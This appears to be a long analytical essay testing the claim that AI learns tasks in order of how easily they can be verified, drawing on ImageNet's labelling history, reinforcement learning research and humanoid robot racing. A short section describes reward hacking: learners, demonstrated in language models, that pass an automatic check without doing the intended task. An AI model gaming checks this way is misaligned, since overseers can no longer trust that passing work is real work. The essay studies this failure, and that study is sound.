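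A program can check a finished Sudoku grid without being able to solve one, but a program that checks whether a photograph shows a cat has to recognise cats, which is the original task. Wei uses the term near-symmetry for tasks where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Recognising a cat also fits this category, though people are unlikely to notice because finding and checking the answer both feel effortless to them. Folding a shirt is an intermediate case, since judging the fold takes less skill than making it but still requires working eyesight, which machines lacked for decades.

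Robotics researchers have tried many substitutes for having a person check a robot's work. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 of them and found that the cheaper, earlier and more frequent a verdict is, the less a high score indicates about whether the robot did the job. People can judge any task, and their verdicts come closest to measuring what the task was meant to achieve, but people are expensive, so developers also train models to imitate their verdicts. A rule such as "the cup is on the shelf" is easy to apply, but it requires the cup's exact position, which is available in a simulator but can only be estimated from camera images, so such rules have been used mostly in simulation.

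### Answer keys, rules and explanations

Automatic checks also differ in what they can judge. Wei notes that preparation can make a task much easier to verify, as when someone writes an answer key for a mathematics competition. Kim observes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without the key, checking an answer can be almost as hard as solving the problem. A key works only for problems that somebody has already solved, and labels on photographs have the same limit.

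A rule can check answers that nobody has seen before. *RLVE* (2025) describes training environments in which one program generates problems and another scores the solutions, so a learner can practise indefinitely. Its sudoku verifier tests whether a grid obeys the constraints, because a puzzle may have many valid solutions and a saved grid would match only one. Checking by rule also lets a system like AlphaEvolve improve on the best known solution, whereas an answer key can't reward anything better than the answer it contains. Nobody has managed to write a comparable rule for deciding whether something is a cat.

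Most checks measure only the outcome and do not show what went wrong. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern compares this to running a business in which the only feedback, after millions of decisions, is whether it goes bankrupt. He also quotes Karpathy's account of training a network to play the video game Pong. Suppose the network makes 200 decisions in each of 100 games and wins 12 games. Training makes all 2,400 decisions in the winning games more likely and all 17,600 decisions in the losing games less likely, including the good ones. These errors average out only over many games. Karpathy's network played about 200,000 games before it became slightly better than its computer opponent.

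Richer feedback reduces the number of attempts a learner needs. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a robot's gripper must close within 25 centimetres of the table. Closing at 10 centimetres passes by 15, and closing at 30 fails by 5, so the score shows how close the robot came. In mathematics, a verifier can judge each step of a proof. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that AI models judged the steps of their own proofs correctly more often than they wrote correct steps.

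A learner can also estimate its own progress. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton explains that a chess program can learn to predict its chance of winning. Capturing a piece raises the prediction, and the rise reinforces the move immediately, long before the game ends. But *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't tell you what the correct answer is, so even a learner with a perfect verifier still has to find it.

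If "easy to check" means that a machine can do the checking with little computation, much of the conflict with Moravec disappears. Machines could check arithmetic and checkers from the start, while people had to check seeing and handling objects. By this definition, folding laundry was hard to verify, so the thesis predicts that machines would learn it late.

On this reading, the thesis can't be wrong and explains very little if people call a task verifiable only after machines have learned to judge it. It makes a prediction only when people could check the task before machines learned to do it.

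### How long a million attempts take

Wei attributes the slow progress of robots to slow iteration rather than poor checks. Robots take a long time to make an attempt, get a score and try again, and he thinks this is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

A calculation with round numbers shows how large the difference can be. If a processor takes one second to check a proof, a thousand processors can check a million proofs in about 17 minutes. If a robot takes three minutes to attempt a chore and put everything back, ten robots working day and night need about 208 days to make a million attempts.

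In one day, the processors can check 86.4 million proofs, while the robots can make 4,800 attempts. That is an 18,000-fold difference, even assuming that checking the robots' attempts takes no time. Matching the processors would take 180,000 robots.

The comparison favors mathematics because it leaves out the time needed to write the proofs. If writing each one took another minute of processor time, the million proofs would take about 17 hours, still about 300 times faster than the robots.

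It also assumes that the robots need a million attempts. Wan and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a system in which a person takes over the controls when the robot is about to make a mistake. It reached near-perfect success at precise handling tasks within a few hours. Each correction shows the robot what it should have done, which is far more informative than a pass or a fail. A simulator can also help by running many attempts at once without physical robots. So slow iteration is a serious handicap, but its size depends on how much the robot learns from each attempt.

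### Has anyone measured the law?

Wei says that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, but he gives no unit for either and no weights for combining the five conditions. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the benchmarks include few of the cases that could count against the law. Narayanan made a similar complaint about discussions of Moravec's paradox, which he said leave out half the tasks.

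Other researchers have quantified the idea. *The Novelty Bottleneck* models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, with verifiability as a quantity from 0 to 1. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates 17,893 tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations, by how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. The ratings are judgements rather than training results. Because physical tasks that fail an initial feasibility test score zero, the index assumes that physical work is harder to automate and can't help explain why.

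*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how well language models solve problems and how well they judge solutions, which is slightly different from what Wei's thesis is about. The models were generally better at judging solutions to the kinds of problem they were better at solving. But a model that knows a lot of mathematics should be good at both, whether or not easy checking helps it learn, so the result doesn't clearly support Wei. A proper test would train the same model on the same task with better and worse checks, and compare how fast it learned.

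### The need for a first success

A model learns nothing from a perfect check if none of its attempts ever pass. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested a small language model on a puzzle in which ten paths, each ten points long, lead out from a central point. The model gets a list of the connections and has to write out the route from the centre to the end of one path. A program can check the answer almost instantly, but the model never found a correct route with any of the four reinforcement learning methods they tried, three of which had features that should help when rewards are rare. On an easier version, with three paths of three points each, the model began with a success rate of about 20%, and all four methods worked.

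The failure follows from how such training works. Many methods give the model several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. When every attempt scores zero, none is above average. In groups of eight, for example, a model that succeeds 20% of the time will have at least one success in 83% of its groups, but a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have one in fewer than 1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task that could be checked exactly but was far beyond the model's ability. The score stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, and the model learned nothing.

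Prakash and Buvanesh got past the barrier by mixing in easier puzzles with five paths of five points. The model learned these and then solved the harder ones. Not every easy puzzle helped. The model often learned to explore two paths and then commit to an answer if the easy puzzles had only two paths. When trained on puzzles with five paths of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections, which didn't work for longer paths.

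Demonstrations can also provide the first successes. *Wan-R1* (2026) used an exact check to train a video-generating model to solve mazes. Reinforcement learning alone gave poor results because the original model almost never solved a maze, so the model had to train on examples first. Karpathy calls such imitation one of the weaker means of training, but reinforcement learning, the stronger one, depended on it here.

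Sutton disagrees that imitation provides a useful prior. When Patel suggested that copying human text gives language models reasonable approaches to a problem, which they can then improve through experience, Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at the truth. In his view, a system that only predicts what people would say has no truth to guess at, because nothing defines the right thing to say. He may be right about what knowledge is, but the maze results favour Patel on the practical question, since only the model that had copied examples could benefit from practice.

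Verifiability is therefore not enough by itself, since a learner also needs a prior good enough to succeed occasionally.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Work that nobody would want can also pass a check. If a rule checks only whether the cup is on the shelf, a robot would pass even if it swept everything else onto the floor to make room. Wan and colleagues warn that a robot trained against such a rule may learn to pass without doing the task, though so far researchers have demonstrated this in language models rather than robots. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in an ordinary exam, because training reinforces the use of any loophole the learner happens to find.

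Writing more checks automatically doesn't remove the difficulty. *Veritas* (2026) compared AI-written verifiers with the official ones for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. The AI-written verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong solutions. Rejecting correct solutions slows learning, but accepting wrong ones is usually worse because it trains the learner to produce more of them. The safest prediction from the verification thesis is that AI will become good at passing the check, and whether it also becomes good at the task depends on how closely the two match.

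### Checks that evolution may have supplied

Babies learn to see and move without being given the correct answers, possibly because they are born with ways to check their own attempts. Adam Marblestone's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in *Asterisk*, presents one such theory from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and sends the rewards and error signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

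Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but these would be very poor training signals, because an animal can't learn from its own death. Marblestone argues that animals instead evolved built-in rewards for intermediate things, such as food, warmth, play and exploration.

The steering subsystem also needs a way to detect when to give a reward. Part of the answer may be the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that responds to motion, faces and threats before the cortex has learned to recognize a face. A crude detector like this can train a better one. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a computer model that started with a simple built-in cue for one object making another move. The cue picked out hands, since hands move things. The model then used hands and a built-in face detector to learn to tell where people are looking, because people tend to look at what their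 hands are doing.

Songbirds provide better evidence, because researchers have observed the signal itself. A young bird memorises the song of an older one and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. This gives the bird an automatic check on individual notes without needing another listener. When it sings to a mate, its brain suppresses the error signals and it performs what it has learned.

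Pain may be the clearest human example. Gwern describes it as a constant check on whether our plans are damaging our bodies. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. Researchers once tried to build a substitute for pain, using gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer. Patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the harmful thing and switched it on again. Natural pain is harder to bypass because people can't turn it off.

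Balance and curiosity could work similarly. A toddler who starts to topple gets a signal from the inner ear almost immediately, and feels the impact soon afterwards if they hit the floor. In his interview with Patel, Sutton suggested that an animal's reward should include understanding its environment better, as well as pleasure and the avoidance of pain. A baby who drops a toy can check a prediction within a second by watching it fall.

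If this theory is right, the evolutionary account and the verification thesis complement each other. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to build checks for seeing and moving, and almost no time to build any for algebra. A child notices a stumble at once but needs a teacher to point out a mistake in addition. Computers, by contrast, can check a sum exactly but have no inborn sense that a grip is slipping. These different starting checks would partly explain why the order of difficulty differs between people and machines.

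The theory could also explain how a small genome holds so much useful inheritance. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel remarks that a programmer can write a reward rule in a single line of code, so even a thousand of them would take up little space. At 80 characters a line, they would take up 80 kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of the genome's 750 megabytes. The biological version must take up more space, since the genome also has to encode the senses and circuits that trigger each reward.

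Marblestone draws some anatomical support from a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Many specialised circuits would need many kinds of cell, while a general learning system could repeat a few kinds. But those regions also control functions such as breathing and body temperature, so their variety of cells doesn't establish that they train the cortex.

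Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and says its biological details are incomplete. Patel asked whether the brain's advantage might come from how it represents sights and sounds rather than from its rewards. Marblestone said it might, and that neuroscientists can't yet distinguish the two possibilities because they don't know enough about how the brain learns.

Animals that are competent almost from birth, such as the colts Zador describes, are also hard to explain with this theory. They walk after far too few falls to have learned the skill from a good set of checks, so the theory fits human babies better.

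## Recognising objects in photographs

The speed at which people can check an answer can't by itself explain when machines learned to recognise objects in photographs. In 1966, a person shown a photograph of a cup labelled "cup" could tell within a second that the label was right. People were no faster at this in 2012, when machines began to succeed. Within three years, machines had beaten a human score on the standard test.

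### The summer of 1966

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned a vision system for the summer workers of MIT's AI group to build. It would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region's shape and surface, and name the objects by matching them with a list. For July, Papert wanted it to handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the group would try a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then tools and cups.

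The group planned to write the rules for recognising objects by hand. A cylinder, for instance, would have one smooth curved face and another with four edges, two straight and two curved. Programmers who work this way need few checks. They run the program, notice that it has mistaken a shadow for a brick, and change a rule. People could already check the answers quickly in 1966, but the group couldn't have used a million checks, because nobody could revise the rules a million times. Only a program that learns from examples can use that many, and the plan didn't include one.

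### How ImageNet stored human checks

By the early 2000s researchers had programs that learned from labelled photographs, but they had few photographs to train them on. Caltech 101, a well-known collection, held about 9,000. Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, then at Princeton, set out to build a far larger one, ImageNet. They took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from the general to the specific, as in dog, working dog, husky. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how they queried several image search engines in five languages and collected over 10,000 candidate pictures for each category. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to pick out the correct pictures.

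In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) recall that they first considered hiring undergraduates. They wanted three people to look at each of 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 categories. At two pictures a second, that would take one person 19 years without a break, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours. They also considered using programs to help, but thought a machine-made dataset could be no better than the best algorithms of the time. They eventually used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where some 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the pictures between 2007 and 2010.

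Each worker read the definition of a category and selected the candidate pictures that matched it. Since workers made mistakes and disagreed about subtle categories, several people voted on each picture. Deng and colleagues first gathered at least ten votes on each picture in a sample from every category to work out how reliable fewer votes would be. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. By August 2014 the collection had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

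Labelling turns each of these human checks into a stored answer that a program can reuse. If a network goes through 1.2 million photographs 50 times, it needs 60 million checks. At two checks a second, a person working day and night would take almost a year to make them, and would have to start again for the next network. With stored answers, people need to label the photographs only once. The answers cover only those photographs, but a network trained on them can name objects in new ones.

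The method worked partly because checking an answer is faster than finding one. The search engines had already supplied a guess, so the workers only had to accept or reject it. Choosing the right name out of a thousand takes the same skill but much more time. When Russakovsky and colleagues asked people to choose, each picture took about a minute on average, roughly 120 times the half-second that Li and Deng allowed for a yes or no.

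This quick check was less reliable than it first appeared. An independent group reviewed a sample for Deng and colleagues and judged 99.7% of the pictures correctly labelled. But *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that labellers chose another label at least as often as ImageNet's for nearly 40% of images.

 

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven people to relabel the 50,000 pictures that researchers use most often for testing, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. About another third of the pictures showed objects from more than one category. A yes-or-no question probably makes it easy to accept a label that is almost right. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife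 biologist in Utah. The reviewers who arrived at 99.7% may have missed such errors for the same reason the original workers did.

### The 2012 competition

From 2010, ImageNet's creators ran a yearly competition for programs that recognise objects. They provided about 1.2 million training photographs, labelled in 1,000 categories, and each program had to name the main object in at least 100,000 new photographs. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it was marked wrong only if none of them matched the label.

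| Year | Labelled training photographs | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.26 million | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 1.23 million | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 1.28 million | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 1.28 million | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 1.28 million | 6.7% |
| February 2015 (outside the competition) | 1.28 million | 4.94% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from Tokyo. Until then, the leading programs worked in stages that researchers tuned by hand. People decided which features of a picture to measure, and the program learned only how to sort pictures by those measurements.

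The Toronto team instead trained a convolutional neural network, which learns the features as well. The network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to a particular pattern. Further layers of filters then detect patterns in those responses. Training sets the numbers in every filter. The first layer mostly learns to detect edges and textures without being programmed to.

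Sliding filters over a picture means repeating the same simple arithmetic a vast number of times. Graphics processors, the chips that draw images in video games, can do many of these calculations at once. The Toronto network took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards.

Russakovsky and colleagues also measured how well people did. One person practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 from the test and got 5.1% wrong. A second person, who had practised on only 100, got 12.0% of 258 pictures wrong. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the first machine error rate below 5.1%, at 4.94%. The difference amounts to two or three pictures in 1,500, which is far too small to establish that the machine was better than even this one person. By 2016 the winning error rate had fallen to about 3%, low enough to remove that doubt.

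### Data, computing power or labels

All the teams in 2012 could use the same photographs and labels, so neither can explain why Toronto beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points. Between 2010 and 2015, the lowest error fell by more than four-fifths, though the number of training photographs hardly changed. Researchers did begin training whole networks on graphics processors in that period, which fits both Moravec's argument about computing power and the history in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

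Computing power would probably not have been enough without ImageNet, however. A large network can memorise a few thousand photographs without learning anything that helps with new ones. Russakovsky and colleagues credit the amount of training data as well as graphics processors and efficient programs. The Toronto team also entered a version trained on additional ImageNet pictures, which reduced the error from 16.4% to 15.3%, so adding data beyond the first million photographs helped much less than changing the method had. A better test of ImageNet's importance would be to train the same network on 10,000 photographs and on a million.

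Some of the later progress came from ideas that needed no new data or labels. A signal changes in size as it passes through each layer of a network. If every layer halves it, the signal is about a billion times weaker after 30 layers, and training can't correctly adjust the layers at the far end. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that the signal stays roughly the same size if the random starting numbers in each layer have a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of inputs to each unit. With these starting numbers, they could train a 30-layer network that had learned nothing with an older formula. Deeper networks also take more computing power, so it is hard to separate the effect of such ideas from the effect of more computing power.

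Data and verification are also hard to separate here, because a labelled photograph is both an example and a check. Deng and colleagues came closest to separating them in 2009, with a simple program that identifies what is in a photograph by finding the 100 most similar pictures in a collection and counting their labels. It recognised animals better with pictures that workers had approved than with the raw search results. The human checks therefore added to what the pictures alone provided, at least for the methods of the time.

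### Learning without labels

Later methods are a stronger test of whether labels were essential. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, learned from photographs without labels. In this kind of training, the network receives different crops of the same photograph and has to produce matching descriptions of them. Google's SigLIP 2, from the same year, learned to match pictures from the web with their accompanying text. To name an object, such a model compares the picture with each possible name and chooses the closest.

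Volkov and colleagues tested both, along with EVA-02 and GPT-5.4. EVA-02 is a network fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, and GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2026. Each model had one guess per picture. The last two columns cover pictures with a single correct label, split by whether ImageNet's original label was right.

| Model | Correct overall | Original label right | Original label wrong |
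|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | 87.7% | 94.1% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |

SigLIP 2 came within 2.4 points of EVA-02, so by 2025 a machine could recognise objects very well without a paid workforce to label its training pictures. Its training still depended on people, because someone who posts a photograph with the caption "our new whippet" supplies a free label, if not always a reliable one. DINOv3 was first trained without captions or other labels, but it needs labels afterwards to connect visual features with words, because pictures alone can't show that English speakers call a certain kind of dog a whippet. This need for labels is presumably why Volkov and colleagues list it with the supervised models.

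Labels were therefore a shortcut that made it possible to learn from about a million photographs with the hardware of 2012. Developers with more pictures and computing power could later do without most labels. A supporter of the verification thesis can point out that an automatic check was present all along, since a program can tell whether two descriptions match. But any large collection of photographs provides such checks, so this leaves little difference between the verification thesis and the data account.

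The table also shows that EVA-02 was 16 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on pictures ImageNet had labelled correctly, but more than 10 points behind on those it had mislabelled. EVA-02 matched the original labels on 91.3% of all the pictures, but only 88.5% were both correctly labelled and correctly identified by EVA-02. The remaining 2.8%, about 1,400 pictures, must be cases where it gave the same wrong answer as ImageNet, and they make up a third of the mislabelled pictures in the test. Some will be ordinary confusions between similar snakes. But GPT-5.4's better score on the mislabelled pictures suggests that EVA-02 had also learned ImageNet's mistakes, which helped it pass the check without making it better at the task.

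AI models can now do much of the checking. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model that accepts images labels pictures better than untrained online workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either. In an earlier study by the same group, trained labellers reviewed difficult pictures where GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs, and in about half the cases they accepted its answer or added it to their own. Li and Deng had good reason in the 2000s to think machines couldn't build a dataset like ImageNet, but that reason is now much weaker.

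### What the benchmark left out

Defenders of the evolutionary account can reply that a high score on ImageNet is not the same as human vision. The mistakes that Russakovsky and colleagues catalogued support them. Of the errors made by the better-practised person, 37% were confusions between similar kinds of animal, in a test with about 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not thinking of the right category. These are failures of specialist knowledge and memory. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, rarely confused breeds, but 21% of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and another 13% involved photographs with altered colours or contrast. The person made no errors for either of those reasons. Machines caught up partly because they were better at telling breeds apart, while people were still better at seeing under difficult conditions, which is much what Moravec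 would have expected.

People also needed fewer examples. The person had 13 sample pictures of each category to consult, while the networks trained on between 732 and 1,300 per category. Only 5% of the person's errors came from having too few samples. The comparison favours people because they already know what most of the objects look like, although a network trained on a million photographs also has some experience.

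The gap was widest for objects at unusual angles. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and five vision networks on pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, with two possible names for each. Four of the networks got every upright object right, slightly better than people. On the rotated objects, people scored 98.9% and the best network scored 70.1% (guessing would give 50%). The researchers had chosen some of the poses because another network had misidentified them, which was unfair to machines. Without those poses, the best network still reached only 82%, while people were almost perfect.

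The reason might be a shortage of pictures taken from unusual angles. The network had trained on billions of Instagram photographs, so it didn't lack pictures in general, but people seldom photograph a chair upside down, whereas a child who tips one over sees it from every side.

People needed time to do so well. When Ollikka and colleagues showed each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, people's scores on the rotated objects fell close to those of the networks. With unlimited viewing time, people took about two seconds on average. The networks process a picture in a single pass, while people apparently do some further processing when a picture is difficult, though nobody knows exactly what. Even when they saw the pictures only briefly, people made different mistakes from the networks.

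Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both text and images, had already closed this gap, scoring 97.7% on the rotated objects. Training on text as well as images can't fully explain this result, because versions of GPT-4 and Claude were also trained on both and did much worse. Gemini's result came about nine years after machines passed the human score on ImageNet. On the evolutionary account, we would expect machines to take longer to see in difficult conditions than to name dog breeds, but the account doesn't predict how much longer or explain why the delay ended when it did.

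Other weaknesses lasted longer. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, all the models did worse on toys, drawings and other imitations of objects, though GPT-5.4 lost only about two points and DINOv3 lost seven. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58% when it was given only a tight cut-out of each object. Some of these cut-outs were tiny, but the model had evidently been using the background as well as the object.

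*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that models failed to read distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words that people read easily. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so natural selection can't have prepared people for this directly. They may be using a much older ability to recognise things that are broken or partly hidden. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how readily a defender of the evolutionary account can find an old skill inside a new one after seeing the result.

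People and machines are closer on another unfamiliar task, identifying the kind of distortion in a picture. In *DistortBench* (2026), the best model was right 61.9% of the time and the average person 60.2%. A majority vote among people was right 65.7% of the time, but on only 233 pictures, so it isn't certain that the vote was better than the model.

Collections of especially hard pictures can make the remaining gap look larger than it is. Researchers often build them from pictures that existing models appear to get wrong, but a model that answers correctly also appears wrong if the picture is mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabelled.

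## Walking and running robots

Moravec counted movement, along with sight, among the skills that should be hardest for machines, but in 2026 humanoid robots beat the human records for the half-marathon and the 100 metres. In April, Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50:26, navigating the course on its own. The human record was 57:20, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). In August another robot, Tiangong Ultra, won a 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. All five finalists beat Bolt's time, according to Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026).

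A year earlier, in 2025, only six teams completed the half-marathon, and operators had to guide their robots all the way, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

| Race | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
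| Half-marathon | over 2.5 hours | 50:26 | 57:20 |

The robots were much worse at stopping. The day before the final, Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, hit the padded barrier behind the finish line and fell with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at UCLA, called the time a significant milestone in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), but he thought the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake. Only one team finished the 4 × 100-metre relay, in 4:11.44, according to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). That is more than six times as long as Tiangong Ultra took to run 400 metres alone.

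Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reports that many roboticists were unimpressed by the feat and consider running fast on a known course far easier for a machine than folding laundry. The evolutionary account doesn't obviously predict this, since both are physical skills that people perform without much thought.

### How a simulated robot learns to walk

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) had a small robot called Minitaur learn to walk by physical trial and error. They designed their method to need few attempts, because practice on a real robot takes a long time and can break it.

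A simulated robot can fall over repeatedly without being damaged. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used simulation to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, to walk.

1. A physics program simulates 4,096 copies of the robot on one graphics processor and gives each copy a speed and direction to follow.
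2. Fifty times a second, a neural network takes in each copy's joint positions, its movement and the height of the ground around it, and chooses a target position for every joint.
3. A formula scores how well each copy is moving.
4. After about half a second of simulated time, reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the network. Any copy that has fallen on its body starts again.
5. Throughout training, the program varies how slippery the ground is, adds errors to the sensor readings and gives each copy a push every ten seconds.
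6. The researchers load the finished network onto the real robot, where it does no further learning.

The formula in step 3 has nine terms. The largest reward is exp(−*e*²/0.25), where *e* is the difference between the commanded and actual speed in metres per second. A copy that matches the command exactly scores 1, one off by half a metre per second scores 0.37, and one off by a metre per second scores 0.02. Other terms subtract points for bouncing, rocking, jerky movements, straining the motors and knocking the legs against things, and one adds points for longer steps.

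The robots always ended up trotting, although nothing in the formula describes how a four-legged animal walks. They sometimes dragged a leg or held their bodies oddly high, and the researchers adjusted the weights of the formula's terms until this stopped. When the researchers tried the same method on a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk.

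The robots needed early successes, as did the language model that learned path puzzles only after practising on easier ones. Each copy of the robot started on easy ground. It moved up a level if it crossed its patch, and down a level if it covered less than half the distance it should have. Higher levels might have higher steps, which rose from 5 to 20 centimetres.

Training on flat ground took less than four minutes, and training on rough ground took less than 20. Earlier controllers for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours. The new rough-ground run contained 1,500 rounds of 98,304 steps. Each step lasted a fiftieth of a second, which adds up to 34 days of walking.

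Step 5 is included because no simulator is exactly right. A controller that works in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds is more likely to work in the real one. The real ANYmal climbed stairs and got over obstacles, but its laser scanner produced a poor map of the ground, so Rudin and colleagues limited it to 0.6 metres per second, about half normal walking pace.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, used a larger version of this method to make a humanoid sprint. They simulated 32,768 copies of a 1.8-metre-tall robot on eight graphics processors for about 15 hours. Four-fifths of the weight in the reward was for following commands and staying within the machine's limits, and the rest was for moving like a person. For this last part, additional networks learned to distinguish the robot's movements from recordings of people standing, turning, walking and running,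 and the robot scored more when its movements resembled the recordings. The controller went straight from the simulator to the real robot, which ran 100 metres on a track in 14 seconds.

### What made the record-setting robots fast

Tiangong Ultra ran more than 60% faster than that, and how it learned to run is less clear. The best evidence comes from Tien Kung Omni, a smaller robot by the same developer, which won its 400-metre final in 45.66 seconds with its hands held up as if covering its face. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), the company's motion control expert Han Gang explains that the engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, but the robot drifted away from it while practising for rewards in a simulator. Swinging the arms quickly overheats the shoulder joints and wastes energy, and holding them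 up lets the robot last the whole distance.

Tiangong Ultra probably learned in a similar way, since the same company built it. But the upgrades that Beijing Review lists for 2026 are mostly physical. The robot got better joints, a lighter frame and a more streamlined body. It also got improved motion control and a map of the track, so it no longer had to follow the painted lines.

*这个“机器人迷”长大后，主导研发了两款人形机器人* (贾, 2026) reports that Yan Bin, Honor's chief robot architect, told a press conference that joints can pass 100°C during long, fast runs, which limits speed and distance. Honor gave Lightning a liquid cooling system, carried like a backpack. According to Popa, Honor also lengthened the robot's legs by ten centimetres before the August games.

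Hardware probably explains much of the improvement since 2025. The training method was already four years old when the winning robot took 21.50 seconds. At top speed, the hip and knee motors of the sprinter built by Huang and colleagues were at about 99% of their maximum torque, and the robot ran faster in simulation when the researchers raised that limit. A shorter robot with weaker motors, trained the same way, ran 100 metres in 22 seconds, compared with the sprinter's 14.

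The 400-metre final in August supports the same conclusion. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports that three of the four teams used Lightning robots and finished within 0.63 seconds of each other, more than a second behind Tiangong Ultra. The similar times are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the three teams may have shared Honor's software as well as its robot.

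Batteries matter less over 100 metres, where they need to last only nine seconds, than over a half-marathon. But robots would not have learned to run just by getting stronger motors or bigger batteries. Simulated training can explain how they came to run well, while better hardware probably explains much of the difference in speed between slow robots and record-setting ones.

### Legs before hands

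The four-legged robot ANYmal was climbing real stairs by 2021, but robots began to fold laundry reliably only in 2026. If the oldest skills are the hardest to reproduce, walking should have taken longer than handling objects. Four-legged animals were walking on land more than 350 million years ago, while primates have had grasping hands for perhaps 55 million years, and the oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old.

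A defender of Moravec could object that Lightning runs on two legs. Our ancestors have walked upright for only about four to seven million years, so upright running is younger than the primate grip, and machines learned these two skills in the order Moravec's account predicts. But the objection doesn't apply to ANYmal, which walks on four legs. That is by far the oldest of these skills, and machines could do it well years before they could handle a shirt.

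Erdil's version of the account, in which a skill must be strongly selected as well as old, doesn't clearly fix the problem either. An animal that can't run from a predator dies, so selection for locomotion should have been at least as strong as selection for skilled hands. In his original argument, Moravec treats movement as one large category and gives no reason for legs and hands to differ.

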